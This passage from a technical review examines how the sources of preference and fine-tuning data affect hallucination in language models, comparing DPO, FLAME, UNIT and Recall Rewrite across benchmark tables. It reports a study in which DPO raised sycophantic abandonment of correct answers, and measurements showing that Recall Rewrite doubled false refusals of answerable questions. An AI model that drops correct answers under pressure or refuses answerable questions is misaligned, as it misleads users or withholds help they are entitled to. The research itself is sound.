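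The differences in real data are large. Curci and colleagues paired larger models with smaller ones from the same family and always labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. With Google's Gemma 2 models, the preferred answer was longer in 87% of pairs. With two OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, it was longer in only 48%, so length did not indicate which answer was preferred. But a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold type and headings, separated the two OLMo models' answers to mathematics problems with a score of 83%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For another pair of models, the score was 100%.

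During training, the share of pairs with a positive margin was about 27 percentage points higher for single-source pairs than for pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge. The models trained on single-source pairs were no better, which suggests that they were learning to recognise the source. Curci and colleagues didn't test this by editing the formatting and retraining, so the evidence is indirect.

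Huang and Goyal kept the answers the same and changed only the ranking rule. Always choosing Gemma's answer halved the average gap in reward-model score between chosen and rejected answers, compared with letting the reward model pick the winner. The differences in wording were identical, so the fixed rule weakened the signal about quality without reducing the differences unrelated to it. The trained models also picked up Gemma's habits, including its use of emojis.

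A model can learn things from the difference between two answers that aren't visible in any single pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. One model, OLMo-3-7B, did this 12% of the time after SFT. DPO raised the rate to 35% when the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on the same answers with the labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. Almost none of the training conversations included a user correcting the model, but Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

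Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the reward that best fits such labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities, $\log\big(p_C(y \mid x)/p_R(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting this into the standard solution of the RLHF objective gives the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and complete training:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

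With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so the model exaggerates the difference between the sources instead of copying the chosen one. Suppose the chosen source gives an exact date in 60% of biographies, the rejected source and the reference model each give one in 40%, and the sources don't otherwise differ. The ideal DPO model would give a date in more than 99.9%. Real training moves the model in that direction but stops far short of it.

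In the retrieval pairs of the *FLAME* pilot, both sources were the same base model, with and without Wikipedia passages, so the ratio measures how much more likely the passages made each claim. Suppose the passages raise the probability of "botanist" for Ada Morland from 0.54 to 0.9, and that of "1931" from 0.03 to 0.9. The reward is about 0.5 for the occupation and 3.4 for the year. Familiar claims contribute little because the model was already likely to make them. The largest rewards go to claims it was unlikely to make without the passages, even if every retrieved fact is correct.

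The formulas predict that the retrieval pairs teach the model to favour unfamiliar claims about the people in the training set, along with any habits of style that come from having the passages. They also predict that reversing the labels would at first push the model the opposite way, and that adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

When the model writes about someone new, it may invent a year, leave the year out or fall back on its most common guess. Which it does depends on how the network generalises, and the formulas don't determine that. They also don't explain why the pilot's model made so many more claims than before. Squeezing is an unlikely cause early in training, because the model itself wrote the rejected answers.

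Ranking each pair by accuracy makes an answer's source less predictive of its label, but it doesn't remove every shortcut, because accurate answers may differ in style from inaccurate ones. Some rejected answers are also correct. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) points out that DPO lowers the probability of a correct rejected answer even if it differs from the chosen one only in style.

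Developers can check for these problems with little effort. Before training, they can fit a classifier on length and formatting alone to see how well it predicts the label. During training, they can record $d_w$ and $d_l$ separately, because the loss and the margin don't show whether the chosen answer is becoming more or less likely. They can then check a sample of the model's answers to new prompts for false claims, to see whether the lost probability has moved to answers with invented facts.

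## The model's own answers compared with answers from elsewhere

The DPO formulas show how patterns in a source's answers carry over to the trained model, but they don't show which source is generally best. That has to be tested by experiment, and most experiments measure general quality. The usual test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a trained model's answers with those of a reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for length, so a false claim lowers it only if the judge model detects the error.

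### Gains from the model's own answers

The main argument for using the model's own answers is relevance. The rejected answer is a mistake the model makes, and the chosen one is an improvement it can already produce. If the model would never write either answer, training on a preference between them may do little to change what it does write. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues for using the model's own answers even when better ones are available. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper's findings as generally favouring methods that sample from the model during training.

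Huang and Goyal compared sources by training two small chat models from Meta with DPO. For each single-source dataset, they sampled five answers per prompt from one model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. For the mixed pairs, they took one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. The table shows AlpacaEval scores.

| Source of the pairs | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
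|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Own answers | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma only | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral only | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, ranked pair by pair | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The 7B model clearly did best with its own answers, but the 1B model did slightly better with Gemma's. The table probably overstates the harm from mixing sources, because the reward model chose from five answers in the single-source sets and only two in the mixed ones. Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem because both use the same answers. In those rows, the fixed order did worse for both models and left the 1B model below its starting point.

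### The quality of the chosen answer

The best evidence for outside answers comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not preference training, and used a reward model to rank five existing answers to each prompt. They then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. The results below are for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, averaged over three runs.

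| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while lowering the quality of the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the gap separately. Widening it while keeping the chosen answers the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

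Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, also improved. That is encouraging, but a model can learn to avoid popular myths and still make up obscure facts, such as a botanist's birth year. A reward model's scores also determined the quality tiers, and individual claims were not checked.

Some datasets combine the two sources, with an outside answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected. Pan and colleagues show that this can amount to little more than SFT. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model at every step. If $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair stays close to one half, and the average gradient is approximately

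$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

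This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, scaled by $\beta/2$. The next term in the approximation penalizes moving away from the reference model. In the matching experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and 58.0 on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.8 and 57.1 for SFT on the same chosen answers. So if the outside answers contain unfamiliar claims, we shouldn't expect adding the model's own answers as the rejected answers to remove the pressure to guess.

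The result changes if the rejected answers come from the frozen reference model. Putting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the rejected source in the formula for the ideal DPO model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta - 1}}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the source of the chosen answers. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model is a copy of that source. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponents are 10 and 9, so training aims well past the chosen answers.

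SPIN, a 2024 method, treats human answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected, and its developers reported gains. Huang and Goyal cite it as a success for a fixed ranking rule, but they also cite researchers who got poor results from such pairs. The two formulas suggest one reason for the difference, which is that training stops near the chosen source or overshoots it depending on how often the developer replaces the rejected answers.

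### Learning from the difference between two weak models

Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen answers as a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) is strong evidence against a strict ceiling. Its experiments started from the same Tülu model and used pairs of answers from weak models, where the chosen answer came from the stronger of two models. When Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct generated the chosen answers, the trained model averaged 0.4 points higher across benchmarks than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated them, accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama is worse at GSM8K than Tülu.

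The ratio in the DPO formula explains how this is possible. Suppose the model in training solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, the chosen source 40% and the rejected source 20%. SFT on unfiltered answers from the chosen source would pull the model down towards 40%. For DPO, a correct solution is twice as likely from the chosen source as from the rejected one, while a wrong solution is only 0.75 times as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model's odds of a correct solution are

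$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{2}{0.75} = 4$$

which is an accuracy of 80%. The model improves because the difference between the sources points in a useful direction, even though both are worse than the model itself.

There is less reason to expect this to work for facts. A model that learns to check each step of a calculation can do the same on new problems, but learning one botanist's birth year doesn't help it give another's. A more general habit could carry over, such as taking more care to use stored knowledge or giving more exact dates. The first would reduce false claims, while the second would probably increase them. The average gain of 0.4 points could hide either effect.

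### Useful differences and noise

In Huang and Goyal's experiments, always choosing the stronger model's answer worked badly, which seems to conflict with delta learning. One possible explanation is that Gemma and Mistral come from different developers and differ in many habits unrelated to quality. Huang and Goyal's score, distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), measures how much of the difference between two answers is useful:

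$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward-model score between the chosen and rejected answers. The edit distance, $e_\Delta$, is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

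Suppose one pair of answers has a reward difference of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30. Its DCRM is about 0.000023. A second pair has a smaller reward difference, 0.03, but an edit distance of only 200 and a log-probability difference of only 20, so its DCRM is about 0.000034. The second pair scores higher because less of the difference between its answers is noise.

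Across datasets, average DCRM correlated with the gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Huang and Goyal then used the score to pick pairs from answers they already had. For mixed Gemma and Mistral pairs, this raised the 1B model's score from 20.0 to 24.5, above the 22.8 it reached with its own answers selected the usual way. Some of the gain may come from having more answers to choose from, since five from each model were available this time. Selecting for closeness alone was much less effective. LLaMA-2-7B reached only 14.8 with its own answers selected that way.

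To apply the score to facts, a developer would have to replace the difference in reward with a difference in factual accuracy. Two biographies that differ only in a corrected date would then score very highly. But favoring similar pairs carries a risk, because likelihood displacement is most likely when the model represents the two answers similarly.

### Why the better source can change during training

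The best source also depends on how good the model already is. Sun and colleagues trained models for two rounds, using pairs of either the model's own answers or outside answers from UltraFeedback in each round. The same preference model ranked all the pairs. Before each round, they also compared the model's own answers with the outside answers to the same prompts. The table shows how often the preference model favoured the model's own answers, and how much training on each source then changed the AlpacaEval score.

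| Starting model | Own answer preferred | Outside pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |

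Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so ranking its own answers teaches it little about what a good one looks like, and it needs varied answers from elsewhere. Once it can write good answers itself, it benefits more from high-quality pairs close to its own output. Zephyr reached 33.3 when trained on outside pairs first and its own pairs second, compared with 19.2 after two rounds on its own pairs.

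To check that the properties of the answers mattered, not just their source, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. The Llama-3 answers added 5.4 points in the first round and 8.6 in a second round after UltraFeedback, while UltraFeedback added 12.7 in the first round and 3.0 in the second. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from one model.

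The practical rule is to use outside pairs while the outside answers win more than half of the comparisons, and the model's own pairs after that. It gave the right choice in every row of the table except the second Zephyr row. But the rule could be misleading for factual training. With FActScore as the judge, the biographies written with retrieval in the *FLAME* pilot would usually have beaten the model's own, yet SFT on them led to lower accuracy. The pilot is a good reason not to choose a source simply because its answers are more accurate, though it didn't test the rule directly.

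### Results on factual questions

Most of this evidence has little to do with factual accuracy. Sun and colleagues relied on AlpacaEval, and Huang and Goyal's main results come from three chat benchmarks. Pan and colleagues included TruthfulQA. In one of their results, replacing 10% of the data with pairs in which the rejected answer was the model's own raised AlpacaEval from 34.5 to 39.4 but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7.

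Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, compared sources of answers to factual questions. They had GPT-4 write short questions in Chinese from popular entries in an online encyclopedia, each with one correct and three wrong answers. The test set had 3,462 questions about entries that weren't used in training. To build preference pairs from the model's own answers, they sampled eight answers to each training question and paired correct ones with incorrect ones.

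They trained two chat models, Qwen2-7B on 24,000 questions and Baichuan1 on 177,714. They also tried the other model's answers, GPT-4's answers, and retrieval-written answers, which Baichuan1 wrote with the encyclopedia text provided. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Training | Chosen or target answers | Rejected answers | Qwen2-7B | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
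| None | – | – | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| SFT | Own | – | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| SFT | Baichuan1's | – | 50.0 | – |
| SFT | GPT-4's | – | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| SFT | Retrieval-written | – | – | 55.6 |
| DPO | Own | Own | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| DPO | Baichuan1's | Baichuan1's | 58.2 | – |
| DPO | GPT-4's | GPT-4's | 55.8 | 49.1 |
| DPO | Retrieval-written | Own | – | 18.2 |
| DPO | GPT-4's | Own | – | 5.4 |

Qwen2 scored 5.5 points higher after SFT on its own answers than after SFT on Baichuan1's, but still slightly lower than with no training. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to explain the gap, because a verifier had marked every answer in both sets correct. In the same study, however, Baichuan1 gained more from SFT on GPT-4's answers, and on answers written with retrieval, than from SFT on its own.

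Training on outside answers improved some results but worsened others. After SFT on GPT-4's answers, Baichuan1's score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a given answer contains a hallucination, fell from 50.4% to 12.4%. Guessing should give about 50%, but the scoring counts any reply without a recognisable verdict as wrong, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the very short style of the training answers caused such losses.

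With DPO, training Qwen2 on its own pairs beat training it on Baichuan1's by only 0.6 points, or 22 questions. The standard error of each score is about 0.8 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The same 96,737 Baichuan1 pairs also raised Baichuan1's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.4% in a smaller run, so they improved both the model that generated them and Qwen2. Qwen2 gained from the correct and incorrect answers of a weaker model, much as delta learning predicts.

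The last two rows matter most for the *FLAME* result. Baichuan1's accuracy collapsed when one source wrote all the chosen answers and Baichuan1 wrote all the rejected ones. GPT-4's answers did no such damage when they were used as both chosen and rejected answers. That suggests the contrast between writers, rather than the outside facts, caused the problem. On CMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model that scored 5.4% still got 46.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. It had evidently kept most of its knowledge but could no longer write usable answers, as one would expect if training had pushed it far past the style of the chosen answers.

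Some of the damage may have come from bad labels. Baichuan1 gave at least one correct answer to 115,798 training questions, and both correct and incorrect answers to 98,805 of them. The verifier therefore marked none of the answers to the other 17,000 or so wrong. But both collapsed runs are listed with pairs for all 177,714 questions, so some of the rejected answers were probably correct.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about hallucination. Zhang and colleagues kept only encyclopedia entries with at least 500,000 views, so most of the facts should have been familiar to the models. The test also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that learnt to guess more often would not score lower and might score higher.

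### OLMo 3 before and after preference training

Becker and colleagues ran two tests of long answers on the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The tests, which count false claims and refusals separately, are the same two as in the group's known-share experiment: the 500 biographies and WildHalu, a set of 500 subjects from other fields.

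| Checkpoint | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share correct | WildHalu refusals | Correct claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 7 | 6,939 | 77.9% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 25 | 7,566 | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 29 | 7,235 | 78.5% |

DPO raised the share of correct claims in biographies by 15 points. The implied number of false claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200, but the model also wrote fewer biographies, 300 instead of 491. Per biography, false claims stayed at about 21, while correct claims rose from 9 to 17.

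Refusals therefore explain most of the fall in false claims, but not the rise in the total number of correct claims, since declining to write a biography adds none. The DPO model wrote longer biographies, and a higher proportion of the claims in them were correct, probably in part because it declined to write about the more obscure people.

There was no such improvement on WildHalu. The share of correct claims fell by 1.3 points, and false claims rose from about 2,000 to 2,300 even though the model refused more often. WildHalu has fewer unfamiliar subjects, so refusals could help less, and longer answers left more room for mistakes.

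The implications for outside answers depend on who wrote the preference pairs, but Becker and colleagues give only the name of the dataset, Dolci. Outside models may have written both sides, as they did when Blank and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on answers from two Qwen3 models. If so, a blanket rule against outside answers would have excluded a training stage that made biographies considerably more accurate. The model's own answers might still have done better, but there is no version of OLMo 3 trained on its own pairs for comparison. There is better support for a narrower rule that developers should avoid pairs in which an answer's source reveals its label, and should be wary of using outside answers as SFT targets when they contain facts the model doesn't know.

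## Keeping supervised answers within what the model knows

Human answers teach a model format, tone and how much detail to give, so a developer who discards them over a few unfamiliar facts loses those lessons too. Becker and colleagues compared four methods that try to keep the useful part. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite replace the human answer to a factual prompt with one from the base model, while UNIT and Recall Rewrite keep the human answer but delete claims that the model doesn't seem to know.

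### How each method builds its training answers

For FLAME, Lin and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model whether each of their 3,200 prompts needed factual knowledge from Wikipedia, which sorted them into 1,013 factual prompts and 2,187 others. A request for a brief history of coffee counted as factual, and a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon did not. For each factual prompt, they found the five most similar prompts in the dataset and gave them to the base model as examples, along with their human answers. They then sampled ten answers from it and used all ten as training targets. For the other prompts, they kept the human answers.

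UNIT starts from the human answer. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a revised version of the paper that introduced the method, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) discard the quarter of claims that are most uncertain by claim-conditioned probability. A second language model then turns the remaining claims into a fluent answer. If every claim in an answer is uncertain, an apology replaces it.

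UNIT is used only for prompts that ask for information, because the score can be misleading for reasoning. Suppose a model has to work out $a = 2 + 2$ and then $b = a + 1$. If it writes $a = 3$ and then $b = 4$, the score may flag only the first error, because $b = 4$ follows from $a = 3$.

Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduced, adds a fact-check to FLAME. The base model answers a factual prompt and then expands its answer so that enough is left after the check. GPT-4o mini splits the expanded answer into claims, compares each with five Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. If there are too few supported claims to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

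Recall Rewrite, the other new method, applies the consistent-recall test to the human answer. GPT-5 mini removes the claims that fail and otherwise keeps the answer's structure and style. Here again, the model can write a refusal if too little remains. Across the 3,467 prompts with usable results, the method removed about 13% of all claims and produced 302 refusals. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its characters, and 1,127 answers lost no claims.

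### One prompt through all four methods

One of the prompts is a question about what dark matter is. In the human answer, it is a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gives 27% instead. In the table, the Recall Rewrite row describes the real result, and the other three rows are invented to illustrate the methods.

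| Method | Starting text | What happens to the percentage | Training answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's answer, which gives 27% | Nothing checks it | An invisible form of matter that makes up 27% of all matter |
| Evidence Rewrite | A longer answer from the base model, which also gives 27% | Wikipedia doesn't support it, so the rewriter drops it | An invisible form of matter that astronomers infer from its gravity |
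| UNIT | The human answer, which gives 85% | The model finds other percentages far more probable, so the claim falls in the uncertain quarter | A hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field |
| Recall Rewrite | The human answer, which gives 85% | All ten test answers contradict it | The same as for UNIT |

None of the methods keeps the correct figure. Three lead the model to omit the amount, and FLAME trains it on a false claim. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite also drop anything in the human answer that the model knew but didn't write.

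Sometimes no answer is left after deletion. Another prompt is a request to identify a song from a few quoted lines. The human answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model gave U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten test answers, so Recall Rewrite replaced the training answer with a refusal.

### FLAME on Llama-2 70B

Lin and colleagues tested their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The table shows results for the 183 biographies from their pilot and for AlpacaEval, where the win rate compares each model with the one trained on human answers. Claim counts are averages per biography.

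| Training answers | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Human | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0% |
| Own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1% |
| Own for factual prompts, human for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2% |
| Own and human for every prompt | 48.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 47.6% |

After SFT on human answers, the model produced about six more correct claims per biography than the base model, but twice as many false ones. Replacing the human answers to factual prompts removed 7.3 of those false claims, but also 1.2 correct ones. Even so, no fine-tuned model matched the base model's FActScore.

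The last two rows show the effect of sorting the prompts. Without sorting, every prompt had one human answer and ten of the model's own, and training used the two kinds equally often. Win rate was 3.6 points lower and FActScore 1.1 points lower than with sorting. The likely reason is that a human story about a pig on the moon contains almost no facts to learn, so replacing it with the base model's version does nothing to prevent guessing and probably gives a worse story. A human answer about the history of coffee does risk teaching the model to guess, so it is better to use the model's own answer even if it is somewhat less polished.

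The size of this benefit is uncertain. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points. A win rate of 51.2% is good evidence that FLAME didn't seriously harm helpfulness, but not that it made answers more helpful. The sorting of questions into factual and non-factual was also rough. A question about what went into creating the assistant counted as non-factual, though a truthful answer depends on facts.

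FLAME's gain in accuracy also varied with the type of prompt. It raised FActScore from 38.6 to 41.4 on factual prompts from AlpacaEval but made no real difference on a separate set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts, where it scored 54.2 compared with 54.4.

### What UNIT gains and loses

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on two collections of human answers: LFRQA, which covers specialist questions in seven fields, and the general-purpose LIMA. They varied the amount of LFRQA and trained with and without LIMA. Removing the uncertain claims raised the share of correct claims in all 32 comparisons. For Llama trained on all of LFRQA without LIMA, the removal raised accuracy from 50.2% to 70.5% on biographies and from 73.8% to 88.9% on WildHalu. Qwen gained only 4.9 and 2.5 points with the same data.

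The effect on detail depended on the model. A GPT-4o judge, instructed to ignore whether the answers were true, compared them with those of a model trained on LIMA. Llama's answers were less informative in all 16 comparisons, but Qwen's were more informative in 11 of 16. Shorter training answers may account for part of the gain in accuracy, because claims late in an answer tend to be wrong more often.

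Wu and colleagues also offer a version of UNIT for developers who don't want to lose detail. It keeps the human answer intact and adds a list of the answer's uncertain claims, so the trained model learns to end its own answers with a similar list. Readers can then see what to check, but the false claims stay in the answer. The list will probably also miss many of them, because the score is only weakly related to truth.

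### The 2026 comparison

Becker and colleagues applied all four methods to the same OpenAssistant prompts and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each result with the same settings. The table covers 500 biographies. The figures for false claims are calculated from the other figures and rounded.

| Training method | Refusals | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
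| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite has by far the highest FActScore, and FLAME scores no better than ordinary SFT, but Recall Rewrite's rank depends on how refusals are scored. In this version of FActScore a refusal gets full marks, and the Recall Rewrite model refused half of the prompts. Its score falls to about 52 if refusals are left out, as in the original FActScore. If they count as zero, it falls to about 26, which puts it last, below ordinary SFT at 33 and UNIT at 43.

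The Recall Rewrite model made about 7,000 fewer false claims than the ordinary SFT model, and 2,500 fewer correct ones. Roughly 5,100 of those false claims and 1,400 of the correct ones were in biographies that only the Recall Rewrite model declined to write. These refusals were mostly well chosen. The ordinary SFT model wrote biographies of 248 of these people, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer, and got one claim out of 22 right. Only one of these biographies was mostly correct, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

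Both models wrote about the other 248 people, which allows a fairer comparison of their writing. Ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 correct and 15.6 false claims per biography, while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 correct and 8.0 false. The share of correct claims therefore rose from about 49% to 56%, much less than the 20-point difference between the overall figures. Most of the apparent gain comes from choosing whom to write about.

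That choice depends largely on the refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, the trained model refused 66 biography requests instead of 252. Its share of correct claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's, and it made 2,989 correct claims compared with UNIT's 5,043. Refusal examples aren't enough on their own, though. In the known-share experiment, models trained on the same refusals alongside many unfamiliar claims almost never refused.

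UNIT looks better in this comparison than on FActScore alone, because it removed almost a third of the false claims and kept practically all the correct ones. On WildHalu, it raised the share of correct claims from 76.6% to 81.2%, while their number hardly changed. Recall Rewrite reached 84.2%, but with about a quarter fewer correct claims. On this evidence, UNIT is the better choice if users need an answer every time, but Recall Rewrite is better if a false biography is much worse than none, because more than half of what the UNIT model wrote about people was still false.

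The loss of coverage may be avoidable. The official Qwen 3 chat model of the same size refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, yet it made 6,100 correct claims and was right 60.5% of the time. It was trained on far more data and went through later training stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

Recall Rewrite had a similar effect on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, refusals rose from 3 to 120, and the number of correct claims fell by 30%.

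### Why FLAME may have failed the retest

FLAME beat human answers by 4.8 points on Llama-2 70B, but the advantage disappeared on Qwen3-4B, in an experiment that differed in several ways. FLAME's score of 33.4 there is too close to ordinary SFT's 34.1 to count as harm, but 500 biographies should have been enough to detect a benefit of the original size.

| Difference | 2024 experiment | 2026 retest | Could it explain the failure? |
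|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2 70B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Conjecture: the smaller model may write more false claims |
| Number of prompts | 3,200 | 3,468 | Unlikely, because the sizes are so close |
| Own answers per factual prompt | 10 | Apparently 1 | Conjecture: one sample may fix a random guess as the target |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, falling to a tenth of that | 0.00001 at its highest | Conjecture: larger steps may teach more of the errors |
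| Extra training data | 1,630 examples of grading answers | None | Conjecture, with no clear direction |

If the base model doesn't know when Ada Morland was born, ten sampled answers will probably give several different years. Training on all ten spreads probability over those years, which roughly reflects the model's ignorance. Training on only one teaches the model that year as though it were a fact. Either way, the model learns to state a year, so more samples wouldn't stop it from guessing about other people.

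The best-supported cause is false claims in the model's own answers, because Evidence Rewrite removes them and outperformed FLAME. The closest comparison is a version without the expansion step, which raised the share of correct claims from 34.0% to 37.8% but halved their number. With expansion, both the share and the number were higher. Evidence Rewrite also has a stronger model rewrite the answers and adds some refusals, so the fact-check may not explain all of the improvement.

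This doesn't explain why FLAME worked on the larger model, whose own answers also contained errors. A direct test would train both sizes on one and on ten answers per prompt, with and without false claims. Measurement differences also matter, since the two groups used different fact-checkers, and Becker and colleagues left out claims that their checker could neither confirm nor refute. But each group compared FLAME with human answers using its own measure, so these differences are unlikely to have hidden the whole effect.

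### False refusals

A model that refuses more often will also refuse questions it could have answered. Becker and colleagues measured this with UnknownBench, using equal numbers of answerable and impossible questions. The impossible questions either assume something false or ask about things that don't exist. The false refusal rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

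| Type of impossible question | Impossible questions refused: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite caught more impossible questions in every group but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. In the last group, it refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered. It can also refuse questions about well-known subjects. On WildHalu, it declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although all 21 claims in the ordinary SFT model's answer were correct.

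Some of these refusals come from mistakes in the training data. In 7 of the 302 refusals, GPT-5 mini had removed no claims. One of these replaced the answer to a logic puzzle, which said that someone who had eaten no food that day could not have eaten pizza. In 114 cases, it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that need stored knowledge. Code appeared in 31% of the answers replaced by refusals, but only 14% of the others. A rule against refusing when no claim was removed would fix only the 7 clearest errors.

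Refusing more often also doesn't make a model's remaining guesses more accurate. The Recall Rewrite model's answer about the Pokémon Glaceon wrongly described it as having wings and contained 15 false claims, compared with 4 in the ordinary SFT model's answer.

### General abilities and cost

None of the methods reduced general abilities much. The average score over four benchmarks (programming, school mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions) was 69.8 for ordinary SFT, 69.4 for FLAME, 68.9 for Recall Rewrite, 68.5 for UNIT and 68.2 for Evidence Rewrite.

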